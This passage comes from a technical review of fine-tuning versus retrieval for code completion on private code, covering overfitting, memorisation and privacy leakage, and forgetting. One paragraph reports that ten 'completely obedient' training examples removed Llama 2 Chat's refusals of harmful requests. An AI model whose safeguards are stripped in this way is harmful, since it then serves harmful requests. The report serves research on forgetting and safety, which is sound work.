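The gap is far wider when all of the models' output is counted. Granite with retrieval was roughly 6,000 to 15,000 edits away from the developer's code, because it kept generating code long after the scope had ended. The fine-tuned version was 21 to 1,266 edits away. Developers told the researchers that trimming an overlong suggestion was about as much work as writing the code themselves.

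### Why the two studies disagree

In *Prompt-based Code Completion via Multi-Retrieval Augmented Generation*, Tan, Zhan and colleagues (2024) tested the 13-billion-parameter version of Code Llama using 58 private repositories from a third company, an e-commerce business with about a billion users. The model scored 33.7% exact match as released, 41.8% with BM25 retrieval, 46.1% with the researchers' own retrieval method and 55.2% after fine-tuning. Combining fine-tuning with their retrieval method raised the score to 60.1%.

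| | WeChat | IBM | E-commerce company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code to predict | One line | One scope | Single lines and whole function bodies |
| Training examples | Raw files | Scopes with an end marker | Cut in the same way as the tests |
| Retrieval method | BM25 and embeddings | One embedding model | BM25 and embeddings |
| Number of tests | 50,000 | 173 and 156 | 3,074 |
| Better on its own | Retrieval | Fine-tuning | Fine-tuning |

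IBM's search was probably weak. It used all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a small embedding model built mainly for comparing sentences, and the paper reports no test of BM25. By default, that model processes only about the first 256 word pieces, while the code before a scope could run to 3,000 characters. Unless the researchers changed the setting, the search may have left out the code nearest the cursor. Retrieval improved Granite's function calls in the C and C++ repository by only two edits, which suggests it seldom found anything useful. But a weak search cannot fully explain fine-tuning's advantage, since fine-tuning also beat BM25 by more than 13 points at the e-commerce company.

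IBM's choice of test examples also put retrieval at a disadvantage. All three studies kept whole files out of the training data, but the IBM researchers also searched that data to make sure it did not contain the code the model had to write. Wang and colleagues removed duplicate files but left repeated lines in place, so BM25 could sometimes find the exact answer. Programmers do repeat code, and a tool should benefit from that, so the WeChat result is a fair estimate for routine code. IBM's result is closer to what happens when the code is new.

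The results of all three studies are consistent with how the researchers cut the training examples. IBM's and the e-commerce company's models trained on examples with the same layout as the test, so they learned how much to write as well as what. The WeChat models trained on raw files and had to produce only one line, so stopping in the right place hardly mattered. Some of fine-tuning's lead is therefore probably the format gain that Giagnorio and colleagues measured with a smaller Code Llama model. Neither IBM nor Tan and colleagues report training a model on unrelated code, which would have shown how much of the lead came from format. Format cannot explain the whole lead, because IBM's fine-tuned Granite was still ahead on function calls and logging after excluding surplus text from the count.

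Chance may explain some of the smaller differences at IBM. Most kinds of code had between 13 and 38 tests, so the difference between 146 and 153 edits on 16 Java loops means very little. The distance halved on 80 C and C++ function calls, which is better evidence. The WeChat averages come from enough tests to make chance unimportant, but they cover only one company and one simple task.

None of the three studies both included a model trained on unrelated code and gave every model a good search tool, so a company should run its own test that does both before adopting either ranking.

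### What retrieval cannot supply

A few retrieved examples are a poor way to teach a model when to stop, as the IBM results show. GitHub's *The road to better completions* describes a similar problem with general chat models, which repeated code from before the cursor or overwrote code after it. GitHub trained a specialised completion model to insert text accurately, and one such model can serve every customer.

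Unwritten conventions are harder. The IBM researchers give the example of a logging call whose arguments include error codes, a severity level and a list of values between special begin and end markers. Working from the start of the file, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B supplied three of the required arguments and one optional one but left out the markers. The fine-tuned Granite model supplied usable values for all the required arguments and three of the four optional ones.

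GPT-OSS had no retrieved examples, and a single similar call would have shown it the markers. Training has a greater advantage over retrieval when the convention is a matter of frequency, such as which values programmers usually log, because five retrieved calls may be unrepresentative, while a fine-tuned model has learned from thousands. Granite still chose a different severity level from the developer, but that choice required a judgement about one particular error, which neither past code nor more training could have determined.

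Retrieval also fails when the search doesn't find the relevant code. For code completion, the query is the unfinished code, which may have little in common with the code that should come next. *AlignCoder* (2026) calls this a semantic gap between the query and the target. Yang and colleagues measured its effect by searching with the finished function, which a real tool can't do. With BM25, DeepSeek-V3's score rose from 55.1 to 63.6.

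Combining search methods recovered about as much without access to the answer. BM25 and the best embedding model found completely different code for 64 of the 100 test functions, and DeepSeek-V3 also scored 63.6 when given the results of both. Models with fewer than 7 billion weights gained little from the combination, and some got worse.

Better search would still leave many errors, because fixing faulty logic requires a more capable model. When developers reviewed completions that three large models had written with retrieved code, about 52% of the problems were missing or incorrect logic. The rest were missing dependencies and calls to nonexistent functions, which examples from private code can directly help with.

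### Coding agents that search for themselves

Coding agents change the comparison because they can search repeatedly instead of relying on a single search with unfinished code. An agent can look for a name, read the file it finds, notice another function there and search for that. Many use grep, a command that lists every line containing a given piece of text. *Embeddings vs. Grep* (2026) cites a report by Chen and Flaherty that embeddings were not the bottleneck for an agent working on SWE-bench problems with grep and a similar tool.

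A prepared index can still be the better choice. Rafiei Oskooei, Ilci and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Agentic Search for Repository-Level Code Question Answering*, compared an embedding index with a setup in which one agent sends a second to explore the code and report back. The index was more accurate and cheaper on questions about a repository that could be answered without changing the code. They write that agents such as Claude Code and Codex adopted the two-agent approach quickly, with little evidence that it gave better answers.

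Training can also improve the search itself. *CodeGrep* (2026) describes a model that learned to find relevant files through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results. The model produced high-quality search results for 43% of problems, compared with 7% each for BM25 and an embedding model. Searching well is a general skill, so a company could use such a model without training it on private code.

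Shen and colleagues make the strongest case for training an agent on one codebase. They argue that the specialised model has knowledge in its weights that its larger teacher has to look up. Their Django and SymPy models matched the teacher, GLM-4.5-Air. Their model for the third project, Sphinx, solved 37.1% of problems compared with the teacher's 43.5%, although its score varied widely between runs and there were only 44 problems.

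Those comparisons limited each model to about 32,000 tokens of text, including everything the agent had read and done. Doubling the limit raised GLM-4.5-Air's score on the whole benchmark from 50.5% to 57.4%. At the shorter limit, the Django model had led it by one point. With the longer limit, the specialised models fell behind Devstral-Small-2, a general coding model with 24 billion weights. Shen and colleagues attribute this to training the specialised models only on shorter records, so longer training examples might close the gap. Until someone shows that they do, raising an agent's token limit looks like a better first step than training it on the codebase.

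### Custom models for private code in 2026

In 2024, toolmakers were promoting fine-tuning for private code. GitHub (2024) opened a limited public beta that let companies train a private version of Copilot, its coding assistant, on their own repositories. Microsoft (2024) reported that its Office developers got suggestions more consistent with their own C and C++ code after switching to such a model.

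On 7 May 2026, OpenAI told developers that organisations new to its self-service fine-tuning platform could no longer start training jobs. Existing active customers can start them until 6 January 2027, according to the notice quoted in *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability*, a thread on the company's developer forum.

Sawers (2026), in *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning*, quotes OpenAI's explanation that newer models are "much better at following instructions and formats" and that prompting is now cheaper and faster. This fits the evidence on format, because fine-tuning has less to add if a model already stops where the user wants. But even a newer model can learn a company's private code only from the prompt or from training. OpenAI also has a commercial interest in running fewer separate models, and Tessl, which published the article, sells tools for managing what goes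 into a coding agent's prompt.

Companies can still fine-tune open models themselves, and Sawers notes that Google and Anthropic still offer fine-tuning through cloud platforms. He quotes Laurie Voss of the software company Arize, who says that a few specialist firms, such as the makers of the coding tools Cursor and Devin, train models more than ever, while most others work on the prompts, tools and tests around a model.

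Shen and colleagues argue for open models because a company can specialise one on its code straight away and repeat the process as the code changes. If the company instead shared its code with a leading laboratory, it would have to wait many months for the next training run to include it. The provider of a closed model also decides how long a fine-tuned version stays available. OpenAI will run existing fine-tuned models only until it retires their base models, and a customer would then have to train a replacement elsewhere. A company using retrieval could keep the same search index when it moved to a new model.

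## Overfitting: when further training hurts on the slice itself

Fine-tuning on a small dataset goes through the same examples many times, and after a certain point each extra pass makes the model worse at new examples from the slice. This is overfitting, which is separate from forgetting. A model trained on a firm's Java has overfitted if further training makes it worse at the Java the firm will write next month. Becoming worse at Python than the base model was would be forgetting.

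Stopping training early enough prevents overfitting but not forgetting. In Bethune and colleagues' experiments, the loss on pretraining text typically rose from the start of fine-tuning, while the model was still improving on the slice.

### A run on a small dataset, step by step

Suppose a programmer has 300,000 tokens of code to train on and has held out some newer code. With batches of 32 sequences of 1,024 tokens each, one epoch takes about nine steps.

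In the first few epochs, the training loss and the held-out loss both fall. The model is mostly learning patterns common to many examples, such as the layout of the code and the names of frequently used functions, so it also gets better at predicting new code. Once it predicts these patterns well, most of the remaining training loss comes from details that occur only once, such as a number in one configuration file. The model can reduce this remaining loss only by memorising those details, which doesn't help with new code, so the held-out loss levels off.

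Then the held-out loss starts to rise, because the model becomes too confident. Suppose "customer." is always followed by "getId" in the training code, but by "getName" in one held-out line. Early in the run, the model might give "getName" a probability of 0.2, for a penalty of 1.61. Fifty epochs later, the probability might be 0.005 and the penalty 5.30. Over the same period, the probability of "getId" might rise from 0.6 to 0.99, which lowers the penalty on each training line by only 0.5.

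Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Train-Validation Separation Emerge?*, used artificial data to test how features unique to a single example affect the gap between training and held-out accuracy. When they raised the share of these features from 0.3 to 0.7, the final gap grew from 18.5 to 52.7 percentage points.

Bethune and colleagues saw the held-out loss fall and then rise, in a U shape, in every setting they tested. Early stopping means using the model from the bottom of the U. The training program saves a copy at regular intervals, measures each copy's loss on the held-out examples, and keeps the one with the lowest loss. It usually ends the run only after several checks without improvement, since a single rise may be noise.

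The examples used to choose when to stop training cannot also provide a fair final score, because the saved copy that scores best on them does so partly by luck. A careful experiment therefore needs a third set of examples, used only for the final score.

### Why less data brings the turning point sooner

By any given step, a model trained on less data has seen each example more times. A smaller dataset also contains fewer exceptions to accidental patterns. Ten uses of "customer." might all continue with "getId", while a thousand would probably include some that continue with "getName", which would keep the model from becoming too confident in "getId".

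A low training loss can therefore be a bad sign. *A Systematic Study of Behavioral Cloning for Scientific Data Annotation* (2026) describes fine-tuning a model on datasets of 50 to 7,800 sequences, for 1,000 steps each. The smaller datasets gave the lowest training losses, but the model trained on 500 sequences was more accurate than those trained on fewer.

Training settings also affect when held-out loss starts to rise. In *Unveiling Over-Memorization in Finetuning LLMs for Reasoning Tasks*, Ruan, Chen and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned an 8-billion-weight Llama model on maths problems. A lower learning rate delayed the rise but did not prevent it, and the rise began earlier with full fine-tuning than with LoRA and similar methods.

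### What a repeated token is worth

Until the turning point, repeating the data is useful. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, estimated how useful by training more than 400 models from scratch. They assumed that each further pass over the data is worth a fixed fraction less than the one before. If a dataset has U unique tokens and the model sees them R more times after the first epoch, the training is worth about as much as one pass over D′ fresh tokens, where

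D′ = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*)).

The constant R* sets how quickly repeats become less useful. Its fitted value was 15.39, which makes each pass worth about 6% less than the previous one. For a dataset of one million tokens, the formula gives these values.

| Epochs | Tokens processed | Equivalent fresh tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 million | 1 million |
| 4 | 4 million | 3.7 million |
| 16 | 16 million | 10.6 million |
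| 64 | 64 million | 16.1 million |
| No limit | No limit | 16.4 million |

The first three repeats of the dataset are worth 91% as much as the same amount of new data. Training for 64 epochs instead of 16 uses 48 million more tokens but adds the equivalent of only 5.5 million new ones.

This formula cannot describe overfitting, because D′ never falls, so the predicted loss never rises. Muennighoff and colleagues left out runs in which extra training had visibly hurt. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues, 2026) instead counts repeated tokens at full value and adds a separate penalty to the loss. In its simplest form the penalty is P × R × N/U, where N is the number of model weights and P is a fitted constant. Halving the unique data or doubling the model's size therefore doubles the penalty. This version fitted the loss much better than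 the 2023 formula, including on the 2023 study's own data.

More recent measurements also put the useful number of epochs lower. Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, found that a second epoch was worth 87 to 102% as much as fresh data. Repeated tokens fell to half the value of fresh ones, on average, after four to ten epochs, depending on how much training the model got for its size. In about a quarter of the runs where they could make the comparison, the model ended up worse than after a single pass over the same data. On a dataset of one billion tokens, the best number of epochs fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million weights to 4 for one with 2 billion.

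All these models were trained from scratch, so the numbers do not apply directly to fine-tuning. Training a 7-billion-weight model on one million unique tokens means 7,000 weights per token, compared with at most 20 in Lovelace and colleagues' experiments. But a model being fine-tuned has already learned most of what the task requires, and LoRA changes only a small fraction of its weights. The effects probably go in the same direction, but a company has to use its own held-out examples to decide when to stop training.

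The same caution applies to weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero at every step. Lovelace and colleagues found that strong weight decay cut the overfitting penalty by about 70%. In full fine-tuning, though, it also pulls the weights away from the base model, whereas with LoRA it shrinks the added matrices, which moves the model back towards the base.

### When held-out loss rises and answers improve

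A rising held-out loss does not always mean worse answers. In *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026) trained three base models on long worked solutions written by other models. Every run in the table below had 51,200 steps, with one example per step, so runs with fewer distinct examples repeated them more often. The scores are average accuracy on two years of a US maths competition and a set of graduate-level science questions.

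| Epochs | Examples | Olmo3-7B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51,200 | 17.2% | 15.0% | 8.4% |
| 8 | 6,400 | 36.5% | 33.4% | 29.1% |
| 16 | 3,200 | 38.5% | 37.6% | 25.7% |
| 32 | 1,600 | 38.8% | 36.2% | 22.9% |
| 128 | 400 | 38.4% | 30.4% | 12.4% |

Olmo's accuracy more than doubled and then stayed level, even though its loss on held-out solutions rose substantially and it had memorised its training examples almost perfectly. The Qwen models, however, eventually got worse. The smaller one's accuracy peaked at 8 epochs and had fallen by more than half by 128 epochs.

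Despite these results, extra examples are still worth having if the model goes through them often enough. In a related experiment, Olmo's accuracy after 16 epochs was 26.1% with 400 examples and 35.5% with 1,600, though the second run also had four times as many steps.

Much of the improvement came from finishing answers, since unfinished ones score nothing. Olmo models trained for one epoch completed only 24% of their answers within the length limit, compared with about 89% after 32 epochs. Training on worked solutions with wrong final answers also helped about as much as training on correct ones. Both results suggest that the examples mainly taught the model how to set out and end a long solution, using mathematical ability it already had. This resembles the format gain in Giagnorio and colleagues' Code Llama experiment, where unrelated code produced most of the improvement.

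Loss and accuracy also diverge on code. Ruan and colleagues fine-tuned Llama on general programming examples and tested it on HumanEval. They report perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. After two epochs, perplexity had risen from 1.66 to 1.82, and the model solved 77 of the 164 problems, up from 62. By epoch 10, the model solved 83 problems, although perplexity had reached 4.08, equivalent to a rise in loss from 0.60 to 1.41 since epoch 2.

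Loss can rise without accuracy falling because loss depends on the exact probability of the reference text, while accuracy depends only on whether the final choice is right. There are usually many correct ways to solve a maths problem or write a function. If the model becomes very confident in one of them, its loss on a different reference solution rises, but its answer is still correct. *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners* (2025) gives a similar explanation for multiple-choice tests, where a model only needs to rate the right option above the others. In those experiments, the gap between the right and wrong options kept widening after the held-out loss had started to rise.

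The effect also appears in simple classification. *StutterStigma-TR* (2026) studied models that detect stigmatising Turkish text about stuttering. Held-out loss was lowest at epoch 4, but the average F1 score, a measure of correct classification, was highest at epoch 15.

By the definition used here, all these models overfitted, so overfitting can be harmless on a particular test. It may still do damage that the test doesn't measure. Ruan and colleagues compared a maths model after epochs 3 and 10. The later model scored slightly higher on the main test (76.4% against 75.6%), but its average was lower when the researchers added a harmless opening sentence to each problem (72.4% against 74.1%). Its average was also 2.1 points lower on six less familiar tests, although nearly half of that gap came from one test. The later model's answers were also less varied.

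A company should therefore decide when to stop training by testing the model on the task it will be used for, such as completing recent code so that it passes its tests, and treat a rising loss as a reason to check further. The loss matters directly for some tools. If an editor shows a suggestion only when the model is confident, a confidently wrong model will interrupt programmers with bad suggestions.

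### Memorising code without overfitting

A model can memorise its training data without overfitting. Salerno, Al-Kaswan and Izadi (2025), in *How Much Do Code Language Models Remember?*, trained three sizes of the code model StarCoder2 on 20,000 Java files for three epochs, checking that the held-out loss never rose. They then gave each model 100 tokens from a training file and tested whether it reproduced the next 50 exactly.

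Fine-tuning raised the 3-billion-weight model's success rate from 26.3% to 63.1% on passages that occurred more than three times in the training data, but only from 2.4% to 4.9% on passages that occurred once. The starting rate for repeated passages was high because the base model could already predict a good deal of standard text, such as licences, so a before-and-after comparison is necessary.

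The owner often wants this kind of recall. The model should reproduce a company's licence notice and the name "loadClientDossier" exactly. Memorising them counts as overfitting only if it makes the model worse at new code, for example by causing it to paste in last year's version of a function whenever a new one starts the same way.

Memorisation can also hide overfitting if some held-out examples have copies in the training data, because the model's score on those examples keeps improving as it memorises them. In the invented Run B from the first section, the training loss fell from 0.88 at epoch 2 to 0.15 at epoch 20, while the true held-out loss rose from 0.95 to 1.10. If a fifth of the held-out examples were copies of training examples, the measured held-out loss would instead fall from 0.94 to 0.91, and early stopping would keep the overfitted model.

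The IBM researchers guarded against this by searching the training data for the test code. In *Towards Privacy-Preserving Code Generation*, Catal, Rani and Gall (2025) instead drew the 45 programming problems for one of their tests from the training data, so a high score on that test could reflect either skill or recall.

The base model's training data may also have included the test. *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* (2026) reports that OpenAI retracted SWE-bench Verified after finding that leading models reproduced its reference fixes almost word for word. Shen and colleagues tested their specialised coding agents on that benchmark. Memorisation by the base model could have raised all their scores, but it would have helped the general and specialised versions alike.

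### Private data that the model can repeat

Anyone who can use a fine-tuned model may be able to extract parts of its training data. This matters little if all the users can already read the code, but much more if the training set includes restricted repositories, passwords or a customer's details. Salerno and colleagues found names, email addresses and links in passages their models reproduced.

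The longer the part of a file a person already has, the easier it is to recover more of its text. When the researchers used 250 tokens of the file instead of 100, their success rate on the most repeated passages rose from 63.1% to 81.5% for the smallest model and from 61.0% to 88.8% for the largest.

Salerno and colleagues conclude that smaller models are more exposed, but their results support this only for the most repeated passages. For passages that occurred one to three times, fine-tuning raised recall more in the 15-billion-weight model than in the 3-billion-weight one. Catal and colleagues also found that memorisation increased with model size. A small model is therefore not reliable protection against memorisation, but removing duplicates and secrets from the training data addresses the problem directly.

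Catal and colleagues tested another protection, differential privacy, on six code models trained for six epochs on 25 Python repositories. Before each update, this method limits how much any single example can contribute to the gradient and adds random noise. With the weakest of three privacy settings, memorisation fell by about 70% for licences and almost 100% for import statements, but by only about 20% for control flow, such as "if" statements and loops, which contains much of a company's own logic.

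The models' HumanEval scores did not change significantly. But with six models, the statistical test could have detected a change only if all six scores had moved in the same direction, so a modest drop is still possible.

The guarantee is also weaker than it sounds when all the data comes from one person or firm, because it limits only what the model reveals about any single snippet. A password copied into forty files, or a habit that runs through all of a programmer's code, appears in many snippets, and the guarantee weakens with each one.

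### Random seeds on small datasets

Two runs on the same data with the same settings can produce different models if their seeds differ. The seed is a number that determines the random choices in training, such as the order of the examples and the starting values in LoRA's A matrix. On a small dataset, these choices can change the score as much as the data does.

*Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) reports how results varied across five random seeds on a range of language tasks. On RTE, which asks whether one sentence follows from another and has about 2,500 training examples, accuracy had a standard deviation of 4.3 percentage points. On QQP, which asks whether two questions mean the same thing and has more than 360,000 examples, the standard deviation was under 0.3 points. The tasks differ in difficulty as well as size, so the amount of data may not explain the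 whole difference.

When single runs have a standard deviation of 4.3 points, the difference between two of them has a standard deviation of about 6. If code completion varied that much, developer 5's 2.8-point loss from training on their own code could easily be due to the seed. Averaging five runs of each model would reduce the standard deviation of the difference to about 2.7 points, which is still too large to show whether a 2.8-point loss is real.

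Some fine-tuning runs are more stable. *Switchcraft* (2026) describes a small model that chooses which larger model should handle a request. Across 20 seeds, the standard deviation of its F1 score was only 0.3 points, even though its held-out loss had been rising since about epoch 5. A company can check how stable its own training is by repeating one run with a few different seeds, which takes little compute when the dataset is small. It should then compare the averages, because picking the best seed by its test score rewards luck, just as picking the best saved copy does.

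## Forgetting: what is lost on the wider distribution

After fine-tuning, the WeChat models solved fewer general Python problems. Tests on the wider distribution can reveal this kind of damage, but the definition of a loss varies between tests. A lower score also does not prove that the model has lost the ability.

### Three measures that can disagree

Researchers measure forgetting as a rise in next-token loss on general text, a fall in average benchmark scores, or the number of questions that the base model got right and the fine-tuned model gets wrong.

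Loss can rise while a model's answers stay just as good, as in some of the overfitting experiments. Benchmark scores can also exaggerate forgetting. If a model starts writing out its chosen option in full when the test accepts only a letter, it can lose most of its score while its loss on general text barely changes.

An average score can hide forgetting because gains cancel losses. A model that learns the name of one US president and forgets another has the same average as before, but it is less useful to someone who needs the forgotten name. In *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025) therefore compared models question by question. They gave nearly 30 models the same questions, from 12 public benchmarks covering about 100 subjects, before and after further training. They measured forgetting as the share of all questions that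 went from right to wrong, and counted those that went from wrong to right separately.

### Flips, and how many are luck

Many of these flips could be guesses, because the questions are multiple choice. The researchers assume that a model either knows an answer or picks evenly among the k options. If its accuracy is a, the share of questions it gets right by luck is (1 − a)/(k − 1). The expected share of right-to-wrong flips due to chance is then

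(1 − a before)/(k − 1) × (1 − a after),

which they subtract from the share they observed.

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions with four options each, and gets 600 right both before and after fine-tuning.

| | Right after | Wrong after |
|---|---|---|
| Right before | 480 | 120 |
| Wrong before | 120 | 280 |

The average is the same, but 240 answers have changed, 120 from right to wrong and 120 from wrong to right. The formula estimates that 133 of the original 600 correct answers were due to luck and that 53 of those would turn wrong. That leaves 67 forgotten questions, or 6.7% of the total, and the same number gained.

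The correction is probably too small, because it treats the questions a model doesn't know after training as unrelated to the ones it didn't know before. If the model's knowledge had not changed and it guessed afresh on the same 533 questions, about 100 answers would flip from right to wrong, and the formula would count 47 questions as forgotten when none were. Real models seem to guess more consistently than that. INTELLECT-2, which Harmon and colleagues suspect barely changed during its extra training, showed only 1.3% forgetting and 1.4% gains.

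Qwen2.5-Coder is a real example of average accuracy staying nearly the same while individual answers flip. Alibaba made it by continuing to pretrain its general Qwen2.5 model on code, with far more data than fine-tuning normally uses. On logic questions, the 7-billion-weight version lost 9.5% and gained 9.7%, while its accuracy, corrected for guessing, went from 52.5% to 51.9%. Across all subjects, it lost 7.6% and gained 6.2%.

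Some specialised models lost much more. A 7-billion-weight model that Nvidia trained to reason about code lost 17.7% and gained 6.7%. OpenMath2, a maths model with 8 billion weights, lost 28.8%, more than half of its starting model's knowledge.

The researchers read individual answers and found that the code-reasoning models sometimes put the answer inside a Python program or gave a number from the options instead of the letter. The Qwen coder models also seemed to have forgotten far more when the question came in a chat format than when the prompt began with a few worked examples. A count of flips is more informative than an average, but it still measures how the model answered one particular prompt.

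### Why training on one thing changes another

Fine-tuning minimizes a loss calculated only on the narrow dataset. When that dataset is a firm's Java code, the weights used to predict it also help to predict French prose and Python, so a training step that slightly improves the model's Java can seriously damage its French. During pretraining, later batches containing French would push the weights back, but a Java dataset contains no French.

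Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, worked out how this happens in a very small model that stores facts. Each fact has a key, which represents the question, and an answer. Let h be the model's internal state when it receives the key k of an old fact. Training on n new facts, with keys k₁ to kₙ, changes that state at the rate

dh/dt = −(1/n) × Σ (kᵢ · k) δᵢ,

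where kᵢ · k measures how similar the two keys are, and δᵢ is the gradient for new fact i, the direction that would make its error larger. Every new fact therefore pushes on every old one, and pushes harder the more alike their keys are. Questions such as "The hometown of this person is" share most of their wording, so the similarity is rarely zero even when the people have nothing to do with each other.

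The effect on old facts depends on how varied the new answers are. If the new answers are all of one kind, their pushes add up, and the internal states of all the old facts shift together. The model then favors the new kind of answer whatever the question. If the new answers are as varied as the old ones, most of the pushes cancel, leaving small, separate changes that slowly damage individual facts. Fine-tuning on a company's codebase probably causes a good deal of shared shift, since nearly every example continues with code in the same language and style.

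### Where forgetting happens

A direct way to locate forgetting is to freeze one group of weights during fine-tuning and see how much less the model forgets. Han, Song and Park (2026) did this in *A Deafening Silence* with six models of up to 1.4 billion weights. They trained each on 40 million tokens of Korean and measured the rise in loss on English text and code.

Much of the damage was in the output embeddings. These form a table with one row of numbers per token, and the model scores each possible next token by multiplying its row by the current internal state, h. When a token is the true next one, training moves its row towards h. At every other position, training moves the row away from h by an amount proportional to the probability the model gave the token. If a token never appears in the new data, training only ever moves its row away from h.

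Each push is tiny because p is tiny. But Adam, the standard method for updating weights, divides each update by the recent size of that weight's gradients, so small pushes that always point the same way become steps of nearly the full learning rate. Input embeddings, the table that turns incoming tokens into numbers, are not affected because each row gets a gradient only when its token appears.

In five of the six models, freezing the output-embedding weights with the smallest gradients removed 31 to 51% of the forgetting, and the models learned Korean as well as they did without freezing. Freezing an equal number of weights in the main body of the network removed at most 12%, and freezing input embeddings removed almost none. The sixth model, the smallest, broke down at its usual learning rate but followed the same pattern at a lower one. The result seems to extend to training on code, where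 slowing the updates to the output embeddings removed 53 to 73% of the forgetting in a separate test on three models.

Where forgetting occurs in a model depends on the training data. When Han and colleagues trained three of the models on English instructions, which use ordinary vocabulary, freezing the whole output embedding reduced forgetting by 0.3 to 11.6%. Freezing the feed-forward layers, which are in the body, reduced it by 28 to 45%, but the models then learned less of the new material.

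Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, point instead to the layers nearest the input. When they kept those layers fixed, their model answered more of its old questions correctly after learning new ones. Han and colleagues tried the same thing with Korean, and it made both forgetting and learning worse. Both results may be right, because Zheng and colleagues tested whether a model still answered questions about people, while Han and colleagues measured the probabilities of words that the new data hardly used.

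### The argument that the ability is still there

Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan (2024) argued in *Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting in Language Models via Implicit Inference* that fine-tuning distorts how a model infers which task a prompt calls for, but does not remove its ability to do the old task. For instance, a model tuned on C++ might answer a request for Python with C++, even though it can still write Python.

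1. To answer correctly, a model needs the ability and also has to apply it to the prompt, in a form that the test accepts.
2. Fine-tuning can stop a model applying an ability without removing it.
3. If the ability were gone, a change that supplied none of the missing information could not bring the answers back.
4. Changes of this kind do bring many of the answers back.

Fine-tuning had therefore suppressed the ability in those cases, not erased it. The first two premises are hard to dispute, so the argument depends mostly on whether a given recovery test withholds the missing information.

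The simplest way to test whether the models lost knowledge is to change the prompt. The Qwen coder models appeared to have forgotten less when the prompt included a few worked examples on other questions. Those examples could not have restored lost general knowledge, so part of the apparent loss came from the chat format. The test doesn't show that all of it did, since the models still got some questions wrong with the better prompt.

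In one test, Zheng and colleagues trained Llama 2 Chat on ten examples that told it to be completely obedient, and its rate of refusing harmful requests fell from 100% to zero. Training it on ten examples of refusals then restored the rate to about 99%. This suggests that the model had kept its ability to recognise harmful requests, since ten examples should be too few to rebuild it. But refusing may be so simple that a model can learn it from ten examples with no earlier training in refusal. Ruling that out would require giving the same ten refusals to a model that had never been taught to refuse.

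Their experiment with invented biographies is better evidence, because a model can't infer an arbitrary fact from other facts. They trained a model from scratch on 100,000 fictional people, each with six details, including a birthday drawn from 67,200 possible dates. They taught it to answer questions about those people, then trained it on questions about 20,000 new people. Within 150 steps of that training, its accuracy on the original people fell from nearly 100% to about 10%.

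To check whether the model had kept the facts, the researchers briefly retrained it on questions about half of the original material and tested it on the other half. If the model had lost the facts, it would have scored close to zero. It scored nearly 100% when retrained after those 150 steps, and 96% when retrained at the end of training on the new people. These scores are also stricter than the 10% figure, because they required the whole answer to match and not only the first token.

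Palit and colleagues restored forgotten facts without retraining. They fine-tuned OLMo 2 1B, an open model with a billion weights, on new facts until it could no longer give many of the old facts it had previously answered correctly. For each weight matrix in the model's main blocks, they calculated how fine-tuning had changed it, found the single direction that accounted for the largest part of the change, and subtracted it. This restored most of the old facts. If fine-tuning had overwritten the facts one at a time, removing one shared direction from each matrix would have restored few of them.

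Subtracting part of the update moves the model back towards its starting point, but two checks suggest that this alone does not explain the recovery. Subtracting a random direction of the same size made no difference. And once the model had learned some of the new facts, the edited version remembered more of the old facts than the unedited version did when it knew as many new ones.

In one version of this experiment, the new facts were about invented people with randomly assigned employers and home towns. Recall of the old facts collapsed when the model had learned almost none of the new ones, recovered without intervention as it learned them, and later declined slowly. When the new facts were about real products and their manufacturers, recall of the old facts recovered only after the researchers edited the weights. Palit and colleagues suggest that the type of product helps predict the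 type of manufacturer, so the shared shift stays useful and training never reverses it. They tested only one pretrained model, and the two sets of new facts also differ in other ways.

### When the ability does fade

The slow decline at the end of that run and the gap between 100% and 96% in the biography experiment are hard to explain if all forgetting is suppression. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, found that suppression and erosion both happen, at different speeds.

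A small model trained on English and French, then fine-tuned on English alone, stopped producing French well before step 100. Until about step 100, its internal states still distinguished real French sentences from shuffled ones, and it recovered immediately when French returned to the training data. After that, the distinction faded and the model relearned French much less readily. Results were similar for English and Turkish.

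The researchers identified the cause using an artificial language whose grammar they controlled. They fine-tuned a model on text that used only some of the grammar's rules. The model soon stopped using the missing rules in its output, but it continued to process them correctly in prompts for far longer, in some cases for orders of magnitude more training steps.

The learning rate affected the two stages differently. During suppression, the model is learning to avoid the missing rules and the gradients keep pointing the same way, so t steps at a learning rate of η move the weights a distance proportional to ηt. During erosion, the model has already learned to avoid them, and the steps mostly reflect random differences between batches. These steps partly cancel, so the distance grows only as η√t. At a tenth of the learning rate, suppression should therefore take ten times as many steps and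 erosion a hundred times as many. Luo and colleagues' runs at three learning rates fitted this prediction.

This may be why the facts in the biography experiment survived so well. Zheng and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.000005, a twentieth of the rate in most of Luo and colleagues' grammar runs, which by the same rule would delay erosion 400-fold. The models are too different for that estimate to be reliable, but a recovery test done early in fine-tuning, or after fine-tuning at a low learning rate, will tend to show suppression rather than erosion. Luo and colleagues also fine-tuned two small Qwen coder models on particular ways of formatting code, and saw the two stages only in limited cases.

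Han and colleagues' attempt to reverse forgetting is the hardest result to explain if forgetting is only suppression. After training three models on Korean, they removed the shared movement in the output-embedding rows of unused tokens. If that movement had only hidden intact knowledge, removing it should have reversed most of the increase in loss on English and code, but the best recovery was 4.6%. They found that other changes in the same rows had been compensating for the shared movement, so removing those instead made forgetting 1.6 to 2.4 times worse.

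That does not contradict the recovery of facts in OLMo, because Palit and colleagues edited the main blocks and left the output embeddings unchanged. But it means the damage can be spread across interdependent changes, in which case no single subtraction will repair it, even if some of the original knowledge remains.

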